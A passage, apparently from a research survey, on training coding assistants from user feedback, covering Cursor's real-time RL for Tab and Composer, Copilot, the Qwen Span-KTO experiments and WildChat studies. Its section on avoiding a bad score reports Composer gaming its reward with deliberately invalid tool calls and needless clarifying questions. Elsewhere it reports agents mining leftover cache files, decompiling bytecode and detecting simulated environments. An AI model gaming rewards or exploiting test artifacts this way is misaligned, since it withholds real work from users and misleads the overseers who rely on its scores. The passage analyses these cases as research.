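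GitHub got very similar numbers with a different training method. Its next edit suggestions, a Copilot feature much like Tab, run on a custom model. GitHub first trained it on pull requests, the finished changes that developers submit for review, and the result was worse than an ordinary language model. Pull requests leave out the intermediate edits and contain almost no cases in which the right action is to do nothing. The company then recorded editing sessions from internal volunteers and used them for supervised fine-tuning. Later it added reinforcement learning, with a large reasoning model as the judge. GitHub says it uses live users' reactions to test finished candidate models, not as a reward in training.

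Snowflake, a data company, also used a judging model as the reward when training a new autocomplete model for SQL, the database query language. The table compares these releases with Tab, treating all changes as relative. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Release | Source of the RL reward | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | Live users | −21% | +28% | +1% |
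| Copilot next edit, April | None reported for this release | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot next edit, May | None reported for this release | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot next edit, November | Judging model | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |
| Snowflake SQL | Judging model | +20% | +48% | +78% |

Copilot's May and November releases show almost exactly the same pattern as Tab. GitHub says it made the May model less eager because developers had complained about too many suggestions. Its listed methods include adding more examples in which the right answer is no edit and tuning the threshold for showing a suggestion. A company can evidently get a result like Tab's without training on live users.

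Live training may still be useful because it may be faster. GitHub tested nearly thirty candidate models over one summer and found none good enough to replace the May model. An A/B test also uses data from users, but it only evaluates a model as a whole, whereas Cursor's method trains the model on users' responses to each suggestion. Neither company has published what its approach cost, so we can't yet compare their efficiency.

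Snowflake's result is the largest. Users accepted 26.35% of the new model's suggestions, up from 17.80% for the old model, even though the new model made more suggestions. For every 1,000 suggestions the old model made, users accepted 178, while the new model made about 1,200 and users accepted about 316. The evidence is weaker than GitHub's because Snowflake compared two seven-day windows instead of randomly assigned groups of users. The new model also had 71% lower latency, and faster suggestions are more likely to be useful. The gain may also be large because the old model was weak.

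Cognition's *Windsurf Tab v2* points out that a company can raise its acceptance rate without improving its model, by showing only the suggestions the model is more confident in. Cognition therefore held the frequency of predictions constant when it retrained the autocomplete model in Windsurf, its code editor, and aimed to increase the total amount of code the model helps to write. The new version offers 54% more characters per prediction at an unchanged acceptance rate. Cognition used reinforcement learning and tested the results on its users, but it also fixed the information it gave the model and cut the length of the standing instructions by 76%. Cognition does not say how much each change contributed.

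GitHub reached a similar view about Copilot's ordinary code completions. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company optimised its original model for acceptance rate, which could favour short and simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts the accepted characters that users keep. A newer model scored 20% higher on that measure, and its acceptance rate rose by 12%.

Cognition also found in interviews that some users called a model "too aggressive" while others called the same model "not bold enough", so it let users choose how aggressive the model should be. In terms of Cursor's reward, people differ in how many bad suggestions they will tolerate for a good one, so no single threshold suits everyone. Training one model on everyone's accept and reject decisions produces a compromise, weighted toward the people who type most.

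### An open reproduction with a simulated user

A month after Cursor's post, the developers of RLinf, an open framework for reinforcement learning, built a version that others can run. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how they modified Continue, an open-source coding assistant, to report whether users accept each completion. Pressing Tab counts as an acceptance, while making any other edit or letting ten seconds pass without pressing Tab counts as a rejection. The training program uses these reports to update the model and sends the new weights back to the editor.

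RLinf used a simplified form of PPO, a policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the model. Single clicks are noisy, so without this limit a few unlucky batches could damage the model. GRPO, a popular method for reasoning models, generates several answers to the same request and rewards those that do better than the group's average. It did not suit live use because a user sees only one completion, which leaves no group to compare it with.

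The team had too few live users, so for the published results a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, simulated the user and scored each completion from 0 to 10. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 3,000 Python examples and tested it on about 1,000 others. Its average score rose from 4.532 to 6.897, while a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 6.545 without this training.

This shows that the software works and that a small model can learn to satisfy a particular judge. It is much weaker evidence of coding ability, because DeepSeek-V3.1 supplied both the training signal and the final score. If that judge overrates a certain style, training would push the model towards that style and the test would count the change as progress. RLinf's documentation, *Online RL for Code Completion Agent*, assigns accept and reject events to online training and the judging model to offline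 validation. A team with a few thousand willing programmers could run the online mode and compare it with the simulated one, which would provide a substantial independent check of Cursor's result.

### Real-time RL for Composer

Composer, unlike Tab, carries out whole tasks. Cursor trains it mainly through simulated RL, on constructed tasks in sandboxes. Jackson and colleagues explain that the company added live users because the person who gives the instructions and reacts to the results is much harder to simulate than the computer that runs the agent's commands, which a sandbox can reproduce closely. A model that imitates users would bring its own errors into the training.

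At the start of each cycle of real-time RL, software in the editor turns users' behaviour into signals. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interaction with the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards, and uses them to update the weights. It then runs the new version through a set of evaluations, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that nothing has become much worse. If the new version passes, Cursor deploys it to users of Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model. The cycle takes about five hours, so the data comes entirely or almost entirely from the version being trained.

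Live training is much less efficient than simulation, according to the people who built it. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on the later Composer 2, calls it "pretty inefficient". One reason is that Cursor's live training is strictly on-policy, meaning it uses only sessions from the current version of the model, so expensive processors sit idle while users react. In simulation, the team accepts training on slightly older sessions so that some machines can train while others generate new ones.

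The other reason is that a live user gives each request to the agent only once. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, the company that supplied much of the infrastructure, explains that a simulation can run the same task 16 or 128 times. If the agent succeeds at a task nine times in ten, 16 attempts will typically include one or two failures, and comparing them with the successes shows which decisions mattered. A live session produces only one success or failure, and the reward depends on the difficulty of the task and the user's mood as well as on the agent's work. Training has to average over a great many sessions to separate these effects.

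Live training also requires a model that is already good, because, as Cassano notes, people won't use a bad one and so won't give it feedback. Composer learns to reason and use its tools in simulation before live users improve it. Dzhulgakov calls the live stage "the cherry on top", and Cassano hopes it will become a big cherry. Both men have a commercial interest in the method, so their modesty about it is fairly good evidence that it did not produce most of Composer's ability.

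### The A/B test of Composer 1.5

Cursor ran an A/B test of the updated Composer 1.5 on live users. The agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the codebase, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency fell by 10.3%. This evidence is unusually direct because an A/B test assigns users to versions at random, so a price cut or a change in the kind of customer can't explain the difference, as either could in a comparison of two periods.

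The gains are small, but their exact size depends on baselines that Cursor did not publish. The estimates here assume that the changes are relative and borrow baselines from other data. If 60% of edits persisted before, close to the share of agent-written code that SWE-chat users committed, the new share would be 61.4%. If 20% of replies were negative, as among the Qwen team's engineers, that share would fall to 19.4%, or one fewer negative reply in every 160 replies.

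Cursor gave no error bars either, but chance is probably not the main worry. By a common rule of thumb, about 20,000 independent edits in each group are enough to detect a rise from 60% to 61.4%. Cursor would need more than that because edits by the same person are not independent, but it collects billions of tokens in five hours, so it can get enough.

It is harder to know what caused the gains and what they measure. Part of Composer's reward comes from its edits, and the company has not disclosed whether persistence and dissatisfied replies were also part of it. In the interview, Cassano would not discuss the reward signal for Composer 2. If the reward included these measures, the test shows that training achieved its target on new sessions, but not that the code was better in other ways. Some users may also have complained less because they waited less. CursorBench could have served as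 an outside measure, but Jackson and colleagues mention it only as a check for regressions and report no improvement on it.

Cursor also did not say how many training cycles separated the two versions. A 2.28% gain after three cycles would suggest rapid improvement with perhaps much more to come, while the same gain after three hundred would suggest that little further improvement was left. The company could show which is closer to the truth by repeating the A/B test at intervals and publishing the gain from each stretch of training. No outside group has repeated the experiment, and few could, because it requires a popular product.

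Even a full series of such gains would not measure the loop gain, because it would not show whether a better Composer attracts more work. Cursor reports that the use of coding models in general has grown rapidly, with 10 to 100 times as much text to process, but it doesn't attribute any of that growth to real-time RL. A 2% rise in persistence seems unlikely to have caused much of it.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

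Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking in live training, which is more than most companies disclose. In the first, Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call. Its model, Composer, learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward.

A hypothetical example shows why a broken call could score better than an honest attempt. Suppose success scores 1 and failure scores −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt scores −0.6 on average. A broken call scored 0, because the session was dropped from the data. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping these sessions and counting the broken calls as negative examples.

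In the second case, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits, so the model could avoid a penalty for bad code by not writing any. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged further questions, and the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. The team was monitoring this share, noticed the decline and changed the reward function until the share stabilised. It did not publish the new formula.

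In both hacks, as when Tab shows no suggestion, the model can choose an action that scores zero when an attempt would probably score below zero. Cursor wanted this for autocomplete, since a user who sees no suggestion just keeps typing. But someone who delegates a task to an agent wants it done, and an agent that avoids every difficult task is useless even if its average score is high. A company that moves from suggestions to delegation therefore has to penalize doing nothing, and the right penalty depends on whether the request was clear and whether the task was possible.

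### Do live users make reward hacking harder?

Cursor claims that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but is also more likely to be caught. The company argues that a model that cheats in simulation gets a higher score, while live users who want their work done will object, so each hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

The claim is right about one type of cheating. Constructed tasks often contain traces of how they were made. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which the company removed a feature from a working project and had the agent rebuild it. In one case the agent recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party interface. A live request for a new feature has no deleted answer for the agent to find. Cassano adds that a model can sometimes detect that it is in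 a simulated environment and then uses tricks that work only there. Training on real sessions avoids this problem because there is no simulation to detect.

The two Composer hacks are poor evidence for the rest of the claim. Engineers caught the model asking questions instead of making edits by watching a graph of editing rates, and Jackson and colleagues do not credit users' complaints with exposing either hack. Users' reactions fed into the reward the whole time, yet it still favoured the wrong behaviour. This isn't very surprising, because a person who receives a reasonable question will usually answer it, and can't see that the agent is asking thousands of other people similar questions to avoid work.

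Cursor's argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want, a condition the company states itself. Reward hacking happens when that condition fails. It is also easier to catch in simulation than the argument suggests, since Cursor found the Composer 2.5 tricks through automated monitoring of the agent's work. In both settings, catching it required checking the model's behaviour as well as its score. GitHub had a similar experience without live training, when an early version of its completion model learned to produce longer completions padded with comments, and the company added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

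Live users can still help if a company measures their reactions in several ways and keeps some of the measures out of the reward. A model that asked too many questions might keep its score while people gave it fewer tasks or switched to another model. But these signs can take days or weeks to appear, and Cursor can release several versions in a day. The signs also don't appear when users fail to notice a fault.

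### Feedback from tasks that last hours

In early 2026, most interactions with Composer were short enough for users to respond within an hour of an edit. Cursor expects agents to work longer in the background, with users returning only every few hours. Jackson and colleagues predict that feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

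Longer tasks conflict with fast updates. If a task takes eight hours, users can't accept or reject the result within a five-hour update cycle. Cursor can wait and release less often, or train on work by an older version and lose the benefit of on-policy data. Cassano expects to lengthen the cycle, but at the time of the interview his team was first shortening it to find settings that keep the training stable. With longer tasks, each accept or reject decision would also have to cover far more of the agent's work.

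Cursor's later account of Composer 2.5, from May 2026, describes how the company dealt with the same difficulty in training. Cursor inserts a short hint where the agent went wrong and trains the model to act as if it had seen the hint. If the agent called a tool that doesn't exist, for example, the hint might list the available tools. OpenClaw-RL uses hints in a similar way, but Cursor writes the hints itself. The company credits the model's progress to this method, more training and 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. The account gives no results from live users or for feedback on tasks that last hours.

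Cursor still uses product feedback. ZenML's summary of a Cursor talk, *Scaling Model Training Through Recursive Self-Improvement and Agent-Driven Research Automation*, describes an "outer loop" that turns user ratings and implicit signals into better training data, along with many A/B tests of different versions. According to the summary, agents bring in the vast majority of Cursor's revenue. So the fastest live training Cursor has described, which produces a new version of Tab every two hours, is for an autocomplete feature that earns relatively little. For Cursor's agent, the only published evidence is still the A/B test of Composer 1.5.

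## Controlled training experiments on logged sessions and user edits

Training on stored logs reacts more slowly to a model's latest mistakes than Cursor's live updates do, but it allows a cleaner experiment. A developer can train copies of one model on the same sessions, change only the training method, and compare the copies on tasks scored by tests. The Qwen team did this in *The Verification Horizon* with 125,528 trajectories from the daily work of senior engineers at its company.

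The trajectories contain 535,737 rounds, each made up of a user's message and everything the assistant did in response. Roughly 410,000 of those messages followed an earlier round and so could contain a reaction to it. At the rates given earlier (20.0% negative and 3.5% positive), the engineers reacted negatively about 82,000 times and positively about 14,000 times.

### How a judging model labelled the reactions

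A judging model, Qwen-Plus, read each conversation and decided separately whether the user was satisfied with each reply and whether the user's verdict was fair. In one example from its instructions, a user complains that the assistant can't read a file that another program has locked, so the reply is labelled negative but unfair. In another, a user glances at a recursive function that will never stop and says it looks fine. That reply is labelled positive but unfair, and the judge is told not to treat the function as a good example. The judge had to cite the user's own words. A question such as "Did you forget to add the index?" counts as a complaint, while "okay" followed by an unrelated task counts as neutral.

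The judge considered 98.9% of the engineers' verdicts reasonable, but the team had first removed long tool outputs from the conversations, so the judge often had little way to check whether the code worked. This weakens the result as support for the labels. The team also reports that complaints made up 60.8% of rounds in failed sessions and 7.6% in successful ones. However, one model identified both the complaints and the failed sessions in the same reading, so the agreement between them is not an independent check.

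The judge also sorted the complaints by cause. In 56.6%, the assistant had made an error carrying out the task, and in 21.1% it had misunderstood the request. Omissions, unwanted extra changes, slow work and poor communication made up the rest.

### Three ways to train on the same sessions

Plain supervised fine-tuning ignores the labels. The model learns to imitate every token the assistant wrote, in approved and rejected work equally.

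Reweighted fine-tuning multiplies each token's contribution by a number that depends on the user's reaction. The team used 1.2 for approved work, 1.0 for neutral and 0.8 for rejected. The model still learns to imitate rejected work, but a little less strongly.

Span-KTO can push the model away from rejected work. It builds on KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization), a form of preference learning that works from single labels instead of pairs. The team applies it to spans, where a span is the assistant's whole response to one request. For each span S, the method adds up how much more likely the model has made each token since training began:

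r(S) = Σ [ log π(yₜ) − log π₀(yₜ) ].

As before, π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model. Each probability depends on the conversation up to that token. The method compares r with z, a running average of r over recent spans. Training raises σ(β(r − z)) for approved spans and σ(−β(r − z)) for rejected ones, where σ and β are the same as in the earlier formula for preference learning. Neutral spans provide no preference signal, so the model learns to imitate them.

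The function σ flattens at both ends, which limits how far the model moves away from rejected work. For a rejected span of 2,000 tokens, with z at zero and β at 0.01 (the value that worked best), r is about −446 once the average token has become 20% less likely, and the push has fallen to about 5% of its initial strength. Without such a limit, training could keep lowering the probability of everything in the span, including ordinary and correct code.

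### What the labels added

The team tested the models mainly on SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks in which an agent repairs real software projects and tests check the repair. Aone-bench is an internal software engineering benchmark, and OctoBench measures whether an agent follows the instructions that come with its working environment. The fine-tuning scores for SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro are calculated from the differences and averages the team reports.

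| Benchmark | Plain fine-tuning | Span-KTO | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54.2% | 59.8% | +5.6 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | about 37.8% | 45.6% | +7.8 |
| SWE-bench Pro | about 33.5% | 38.2% | about +4.7 |
| Aone-bench | 14.8% | 28.1% | +13.3 |
| OctoBench | 62.3% | 67.4% | +5.1 |

Reweighting produced nearly all of the gain on OctoBench, where the reweighted model scored 67.0%, but added only one point on SWE-bench Verified. Users' complaints improved code repair most when training taught the model to avoid the rejected work rather than to imitate it less.

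The exact size of the gain depends on choices the team made while looking at the same benchmarks. Averaged over the three SWE-bench versions, Span-KTO scored 47.8% with the best value of β, 45.5% with half that value and 43.8% with double it. Plain fine-tuning scored 41.8%, so the labels helped at every setting, by two to six points. Nearly all of Span-KTO's lead appeared in the second pass through the data. Within the first pass, its best model averaged 42.2%. The comparison is fair only if the other methods also had a second pass.

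The team also had a model grade how the agents behaved on SWE-bench Verified, using the same six categories as for the complaints. On tasks the agents failed to solve, Span-KTO's score was 34.5% higher for efficiency, 26.5% higher for communication and 13.9% higher for avoiding execution errors. On solved tasks, no category improved by more than 6.8%. Efficiency and communication improved most even though slow work and poor communication had been the two rarest complaints, together about 7% of the total. Perhaps it is easier to stop a model from retrying the same failed command than to make it write correct code.

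### Why rejected work still teaches

The team also tested a simpler way to use complaints, which was to discard the work that caused them. Giving rejected rounds a weight of zero lowered the average score on the three SWE-bench versions from 41.8% to 37.2%. Removing whole sessions that had ended in failure or abandonment didn't help much either.

The Qwen team attributes this result to useful material in the rejected rounds. A complaint applies to everything the assistant did after a request, and most of that may have been right. In the checkout example, the agent found the correct files, ran the tests and repaired the time-zone comparison before the developer objected to one function. Discarding the round would lose those steps. The labelling rules support this explanation because they define an execution error as taking the right approach but implementing it badly. By that definition, the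 assistant had understood the task in more than half of the rejected rounds. Rejected rounds may also come from harder tasks, so removing them could leave too many easy tasks in the training data.

Giving rejected rounds half weight produced an average of 35.1%, which is worse than discarding them. If lost information were the whole explanation, half weight should have done less damage than discarding them. Some of these differences may come from chance variation between training runs or from a side effect of the weighting, so the 4.6-point loss is only a rough estimate of what rejected work is worth.

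Span-KTO makes every step of a rejected round less likely, including the good steps, and still does better. This is probably because good steps also occur in approved and neutral rounds, where training makes them more likely. For example, opening the right file before editing it appears in all three kinds of rounds, so the effects partly cancel out. When a mistake occurs mostly in rejected rounds, little offsets the penalty. This would also explain why reducing the weight of complaints made Span-KTO worse, even though complaints outnumbered approvals by almost six to one.

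### What the comparison leaves out

All three methods train on the same sessions, so the gap between 54.2% and 59.8% measures the benefit of knowing how users reacted, not the benefit of the sessions themselves. Measuring that would require the model's score before any of this training, which the team's account of the experiment doesn't give. Plain fine-tuning may have improved the model a great deal, in which case deployment data added more than 5.6 points. It may also have made the model worse, in which case part of Span-KTO's gain only made up for the loss. The 14.8% on Aone-bench is low enough to make such a loss a real possibility.

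In another experiment in the same paper, the team trained a model to write whole code repositories from constructed specifications, and this time reported the starting score, 11.4. Training on 9,139 randomly chosen examples raised the score to 21.6, and training on the same number of examples selected by a judging model raised it to 23.5. The examples therefore added about ten points and the judge's selection about two more, and the larger gain can be measured only because the starting score was reported.

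The team also doesn't name the model the engineers were using. If it was stronger than the model being trained, imitating its sessions is distillation, which can work without users because a developer can give the stronger model constructed tasks. If it was an earlier version of the trained model, the result would be much better evidence for a flywheel. The team describes user feedback as a source of on-policy data, but that is accurate only if the same model did the work.

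The team also did not report a second cycle, in which the engineers would use the improved model and their new reactions would be used to train it again. The paper's conclusion describes current uses of such feedback as largely offline, meaning that developers take it from old logs and use it in a later round of training. The engineers were also employees, so the experiment can't show whether a better model attracts more work. The experiment provides good evidence that reactions contain a useful training signal, but it did not measure the loop gain.

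### Chat logs give mixed results

Liu and colleagues did report the starting scores when they trained two small models on public chat logs. One of their sources was WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their logs. They first applied KTO to praise and complaints, much as the Qwen team later did. They then had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers to old requests, and trained the small models to imitate those answers.

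GPT-4o-mini wrote three sets of new answers: one to randomly chosen requests, one to requests that had led to complaints, and one to those same requests with the complaints shown to it. If complaints reveal a model's weaknesses, the second set should be more useful than the first. If they contain information on how to improve, the third set should be the most useful.

The table gives the results for WildChat. MT-Bench consists of short questions written by people, while WildBench uses longer and harder requests from real users. GPT-4 graded the answers on both.

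| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Praise and complaints, with KTO | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same requests, answered with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

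On WildBench, both models scored highest after training on data that contained no user feedback. Mistral rose from −19.0 to 56.2 after training on a stronger model's answers to random requests. When it trained instead on GPT-4o-mini's answers to requests that had drawn complaints, it reached 51.7 if GPT-4o-mini had not been given the complaints and 31.8 if it had. Vicuna ended below its starting score after training on answers that took complaints into account. On MT-Bench, however, those answers produced the best results for both models.

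Liu and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows WildBench requests less closely because those requests are already clear and detailed. For example, if one user asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should have been vegan, a model that learns from the correction may start to offer vegan recipes to people who didn't ask for them.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute the conclusion that user feedback is too noisy to be useful. They had models revise answers with and without access to the user's complaint, then had a judge check whether each revision addressed it. In real conversations, access to the complaint raised a large model's success rate from 70% to 89% and a small model's from 26% to 53%. Before the test, they used another model to remove complaints that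 reflected only one person's taste, which left 47.9% of them. A developer who trains a shared model on all user complaints may therefore be training it on many personal preferences.

They attribute the earlier failures to judging models failing to detect the improvement. They selected cases where only the revision with feedback had solved the problem, and had a strong model choose the better of the two answers. It chose the corrected answer in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. Judges were also less accurate on problems the judges themselves couldn't solve without help, so this bias could be worse on WildBench than on the easier MT-Bench.

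Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested only revised answers, not trained models, and a model can use a correction in its prompt without learning anything that helps with the next request. A judge that checks whether an answer addresses a complaint will also tend to favour an answer written to address it. On real conversations, the judge's verdicts agreed only weakly with those of human annotators (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was much better (0.81) in a parallel test on answers that the researchers had a model deliberately damage. In that test, feedback raised the large model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6%, but the feedback came from the model that had damaged the answers, so it was based on exact knowledge of the flaws.

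Human ratings of Liu and colleagues' trained models could show how much of the disappointing result came from the judge. The Qwen experiment largely avoids this problem because SWE-bench uses tests to check whether a repair works. But it also differs in many other ways, including expert users, more cautious labels and a method that still trains on neutral rounds, so it is hard to say which difference made feedback more useful.

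The training method matters. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) reports that training on real WildChat conversations, without a stronger model to write the answers, improved results on standard tests of alignment and instruction-following and didn't make other abilities worse. The method resembles the use of hints in OpenClaw-RL, except that the user's follow-up message serves as the hint. Liu and colleagues used conversations from the same collection, so noise in the data can't fully explain why their attempts to use feedback did badly.

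*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) takes another approach to separating users' contribution from that of a stronger model. It keeps only the users' messages from WildChat and has the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 write the answers, so that the model in training never imitates GPT's text. In one method, Llama rewrites answers according to what the user said next. In the other, Llama writes 64 answers to each request, and a reward model scores them based on the user's preferences. A weakness of this design is that users were reacting to GPT's answers, so a request to shorten a long GPT answer may make no sense after a short one from Llama.

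### Edits as preference pairs

When a user complains, the log usually contains only one answer to the request. The Qwen team looked for cases in which a user rejected the assistant's work, the assistant corrected it and the user accepted the correction. It found 9,253, or about one for every nine complaints. Span-KTO doesn't need pairs of rejected and accepted answers, so it can learn from the other complaints too.

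An edit immediately produces a pair consisting of the agent's version y and the developer's version y′, which the developer presumably considers better. *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley et al., 2024) analyzes what a model can learn from such pairs. In coactive learning, the system proposes an answer, the user improves it, and the system learns from the improvement, even if the user's version is not the best possible answer.

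Let R(y) be the value of an answer to the user, which the model never sees, and let y* be the best possible answer. Tucker and colleagues assume that each edit satisfies

R(y′) − R(y) ≥ α · [R(y*) − R(y)] − ξ,

where α is a number between 0 and 1, and ξ allows for edits that help less than expected or make things worse. If the agent's function is worth 6, the developer's version 8 and the best possible version 10, the edit closes half the gap, so it satisfies the condition with α = 0.5 and ξ = 0.

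Suppose the model always shows the answer that it ranks highest. It must then have ranked y at least as high as y′, and the edit shows that this was a mistake. The size of the mistake is R(y′) − R(y). By the assumption above, the gap between the agent's answer and the best one is at most this mistake plus ξ, divided by α. Averaging over many edits gives the main theorem:

average gap to the best answer ≤ (average ranking error + average ξ) / α.

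A model that learns to rank answers correctly will therefore approach the best answers, even if no user ever writes one. The guarantee is weaker when users' edits make smaller improvements. If users typically close a quarter of the gap instead of half, the limit on the right-hand side doubles. In the checkout example, the developer fixed the rule about combining codes. If the gift-card fault was in both versions of the diff, the model learns nothing about gift cards from that pair, but it could learn about them from a later edit.

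The theorem also guarantees no improvement from bad code that a developer accepts without reading. In that case y′ equals y, so the left side of the assumption is zero, and ξ must be at least α times the gap. Dividing by α gives the whole gap, so each such acceptance adds the code's full shortfall to the limit.

Edits have an advantage over choices between two of the model's own answers, because a user can write something the model would almost never have produced. Training on edits is therefore less bound by the limit that Ferbach and colleagues found for models that train on their own selected outputs. Tucker and colleagues tested this idea with an algorithm called CoRLL, which samples several answers, shows the one that the model's learned reward ranks highest, and receives an improved version. It then trains on the pair with direct preference optimization, the formula given earlier for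 user edits. They tested models with 124 million, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on three tasks: writing positive film reviews, summarizing, and answering as a helpful and harmless assistant. CoRLL learned faster on all three than standard training on choices between two outputs, even when the improvements were small or noisy. These were standard research benchmarks, so they don't show how often people's edits in a real product improve the answer.

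*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao et al., 2024) also derived feedback from edits. Liu and colleagues list it among earlier methods that they consider mostly limited to particular kinds of task. Edits to code can also be misleading. Someone may edit a function because the requirements changed after the model wrote it, and training on the original and edited versions would then teach the model to prefer code that meets requirements it hadn't been given.

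### Experiments with simulated users

Researchers outside the large companies have few logs of agents at work, so they often simulate users. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* does this for mathematics, because no open collection of real conversations covers complex reasoning. Its simulated users say where a solution went wrong without giving the right answer. Their comments are based on human judgements of individual solution steps, which makes them more realistic than comments invented by a model. However, real users would miss some of the errors.

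Wang and colleagues tested OpenClaw-RL, the system that turns a user's reply into a score and a hint, with three simulated users: a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher. The tasks came from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. Each user had a style preference but didn't state it in the first message. The student wanted homework that didn't look machine-written, with no bold text or numbered lists. The teaching assistant wanted comments of at least 100 tokens, and the teacher wanted friendly phrases such as "well done!". The model passed if its first answer satisfied the user's preference in three sessions in a row.

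With all three users training one 4-billion-parameter model, learning their preferences from scores and hints together took an average of 10.3 sessions, compared with 14.1 for scores alone and 29.7 for hints alone. Each preference can be stated as a short rule, which makes it far easier to learn than how to repair unfamiliar code. The result shows that a model can pick up simple habits from very little feedback, but it is much weaker evidence on whether feedback makes the model more capable.

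The comparison with memory systems, which store notes about the user without changing the model's weights, is more relevant to a data flywheel. When each user had a separate model, training took 15.0 sessions on average and the two memory systems took 15.1. When the users shared one model, training took 10.3 sessions, while the results for the memory systems barely changed. Wang and colleagues suspect that the three users' goals were related, so that progress on one helped with the rest. For one customer's corrections to improve a company's model for everyone else, the customers' goals would have to be related in a similar way, and most customers have less in common than three simulated people working on the same homework.

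## Case comparisons: models built from product data and models built from simulated tasks

Comparing whole products covers far more data than comparing training methods on one set of logs, but it is less precise because companies change many things between releases. Cursor built Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 mainly from simulated tasks. It then helped SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company (formerly xAI), train Grok 4.5 on trillions of tokens of data from Cursor's product. If session data adds a lot of capability, Grok 4.5 should be noticeably stronger than one would expect without it.

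### Composer 2: an open model trained in a copy of the product

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (March 2026) describes a model built on Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from Moonshot AI. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Cursor trained it further in two phases.

The first phase was continued pretraining, in which the model keeps learning to predict text, as in its original training, but mostly on code. To test the value of this phase, Cursor gave copies of a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of continued pretraining, then put each through the same reinforcement learning. The copies that predicted code better after continued pretraining also earned more reward.

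The second phase was simulated RL. The agent works in a sandbox that is a complete virtual computer, with the same kinds of tools as in the product. Some tools, such as semantic search, need Cursor's servers, so the company runs a "shadow" copy of its production backend for training. It also makes a few deliberate changes to the training environment, such as stricter checks on how the model calls tools.

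*Train What You Deploy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to train a model on new simulated sessions run in the production agent. A simplified training agent teaches the model to work in conditions it will never meet in the product. Stored logs from the production agent have a different problem. The agent also calls the model to summarise long conversations, update its memory and start helper agents, and in a log these calls can look like steps in the user's task. Rebuilding the model's exact input from the log can also introduce errors. How much new simulated sessions improve on stored ones is unknown. The paper reports a three-point gain on 100 terminal tasks, but the gain comes from a change to the learning algorithm, and both versions were trained inside the production agent.

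Composer 2's reward also included rules about behaviour that might otherwise annoy users. Cursor penalised the model for creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished, for example. It also charged for effort x, a weighted total of tokens, tool calls and turns, using the formula

C(x) = [(1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1] / [k(1 − q)].

The settings k and q determine how quickly the penalty's growth slows. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, chosen here for illustration, the first three units of effort add 2.0 to the penalty, while three more units after the 99th add only 0.3. The model therefore learns to handle easy requests quickly but can still work longer on hard ones. Cursor had to know that people dislike waiting for simple answers, but it didn't need users to give feedback each time they had to wait.

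The technical report gives these scores, all measured in Cursor's own setup:

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (starting model) | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

The comparison with Kimi K2.5 is more informative, because the 17-point gain over Composer 1.5 may come partly from a better starting model. The two phases together added 25.3 points to Kimi K2.5 on CursorBench. They added 8.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual, but most of that gain disappears if the baseline is the 73.0 that Moonshot reported for its own model. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning to do Cursor's kind of task with Cursor's tools. The gain on Terminal-Bench is more general, and it is still 10.9 points when measured against Moonshot's own figure.

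During RL, Composer 2 improved both its average score and its best result among several attempts, which is another sign of real learning. The best result would have risen little if training had only made the model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find. Simulated RL therefore seems to have moved Composer 2 somewhat past the practical limit for a model trained on its own approved outputs.

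### How use of the product entered Composer 2

The technical report does not describe any stage that used live users' reactions as reward. Product use still shaped the model, partly because Cursor made its training tasks reflect the most common things people ask Composer to do, including work that public benchmarks mostly ignore. Cursor does not disclose whether individual tasks came from customers' sessions.

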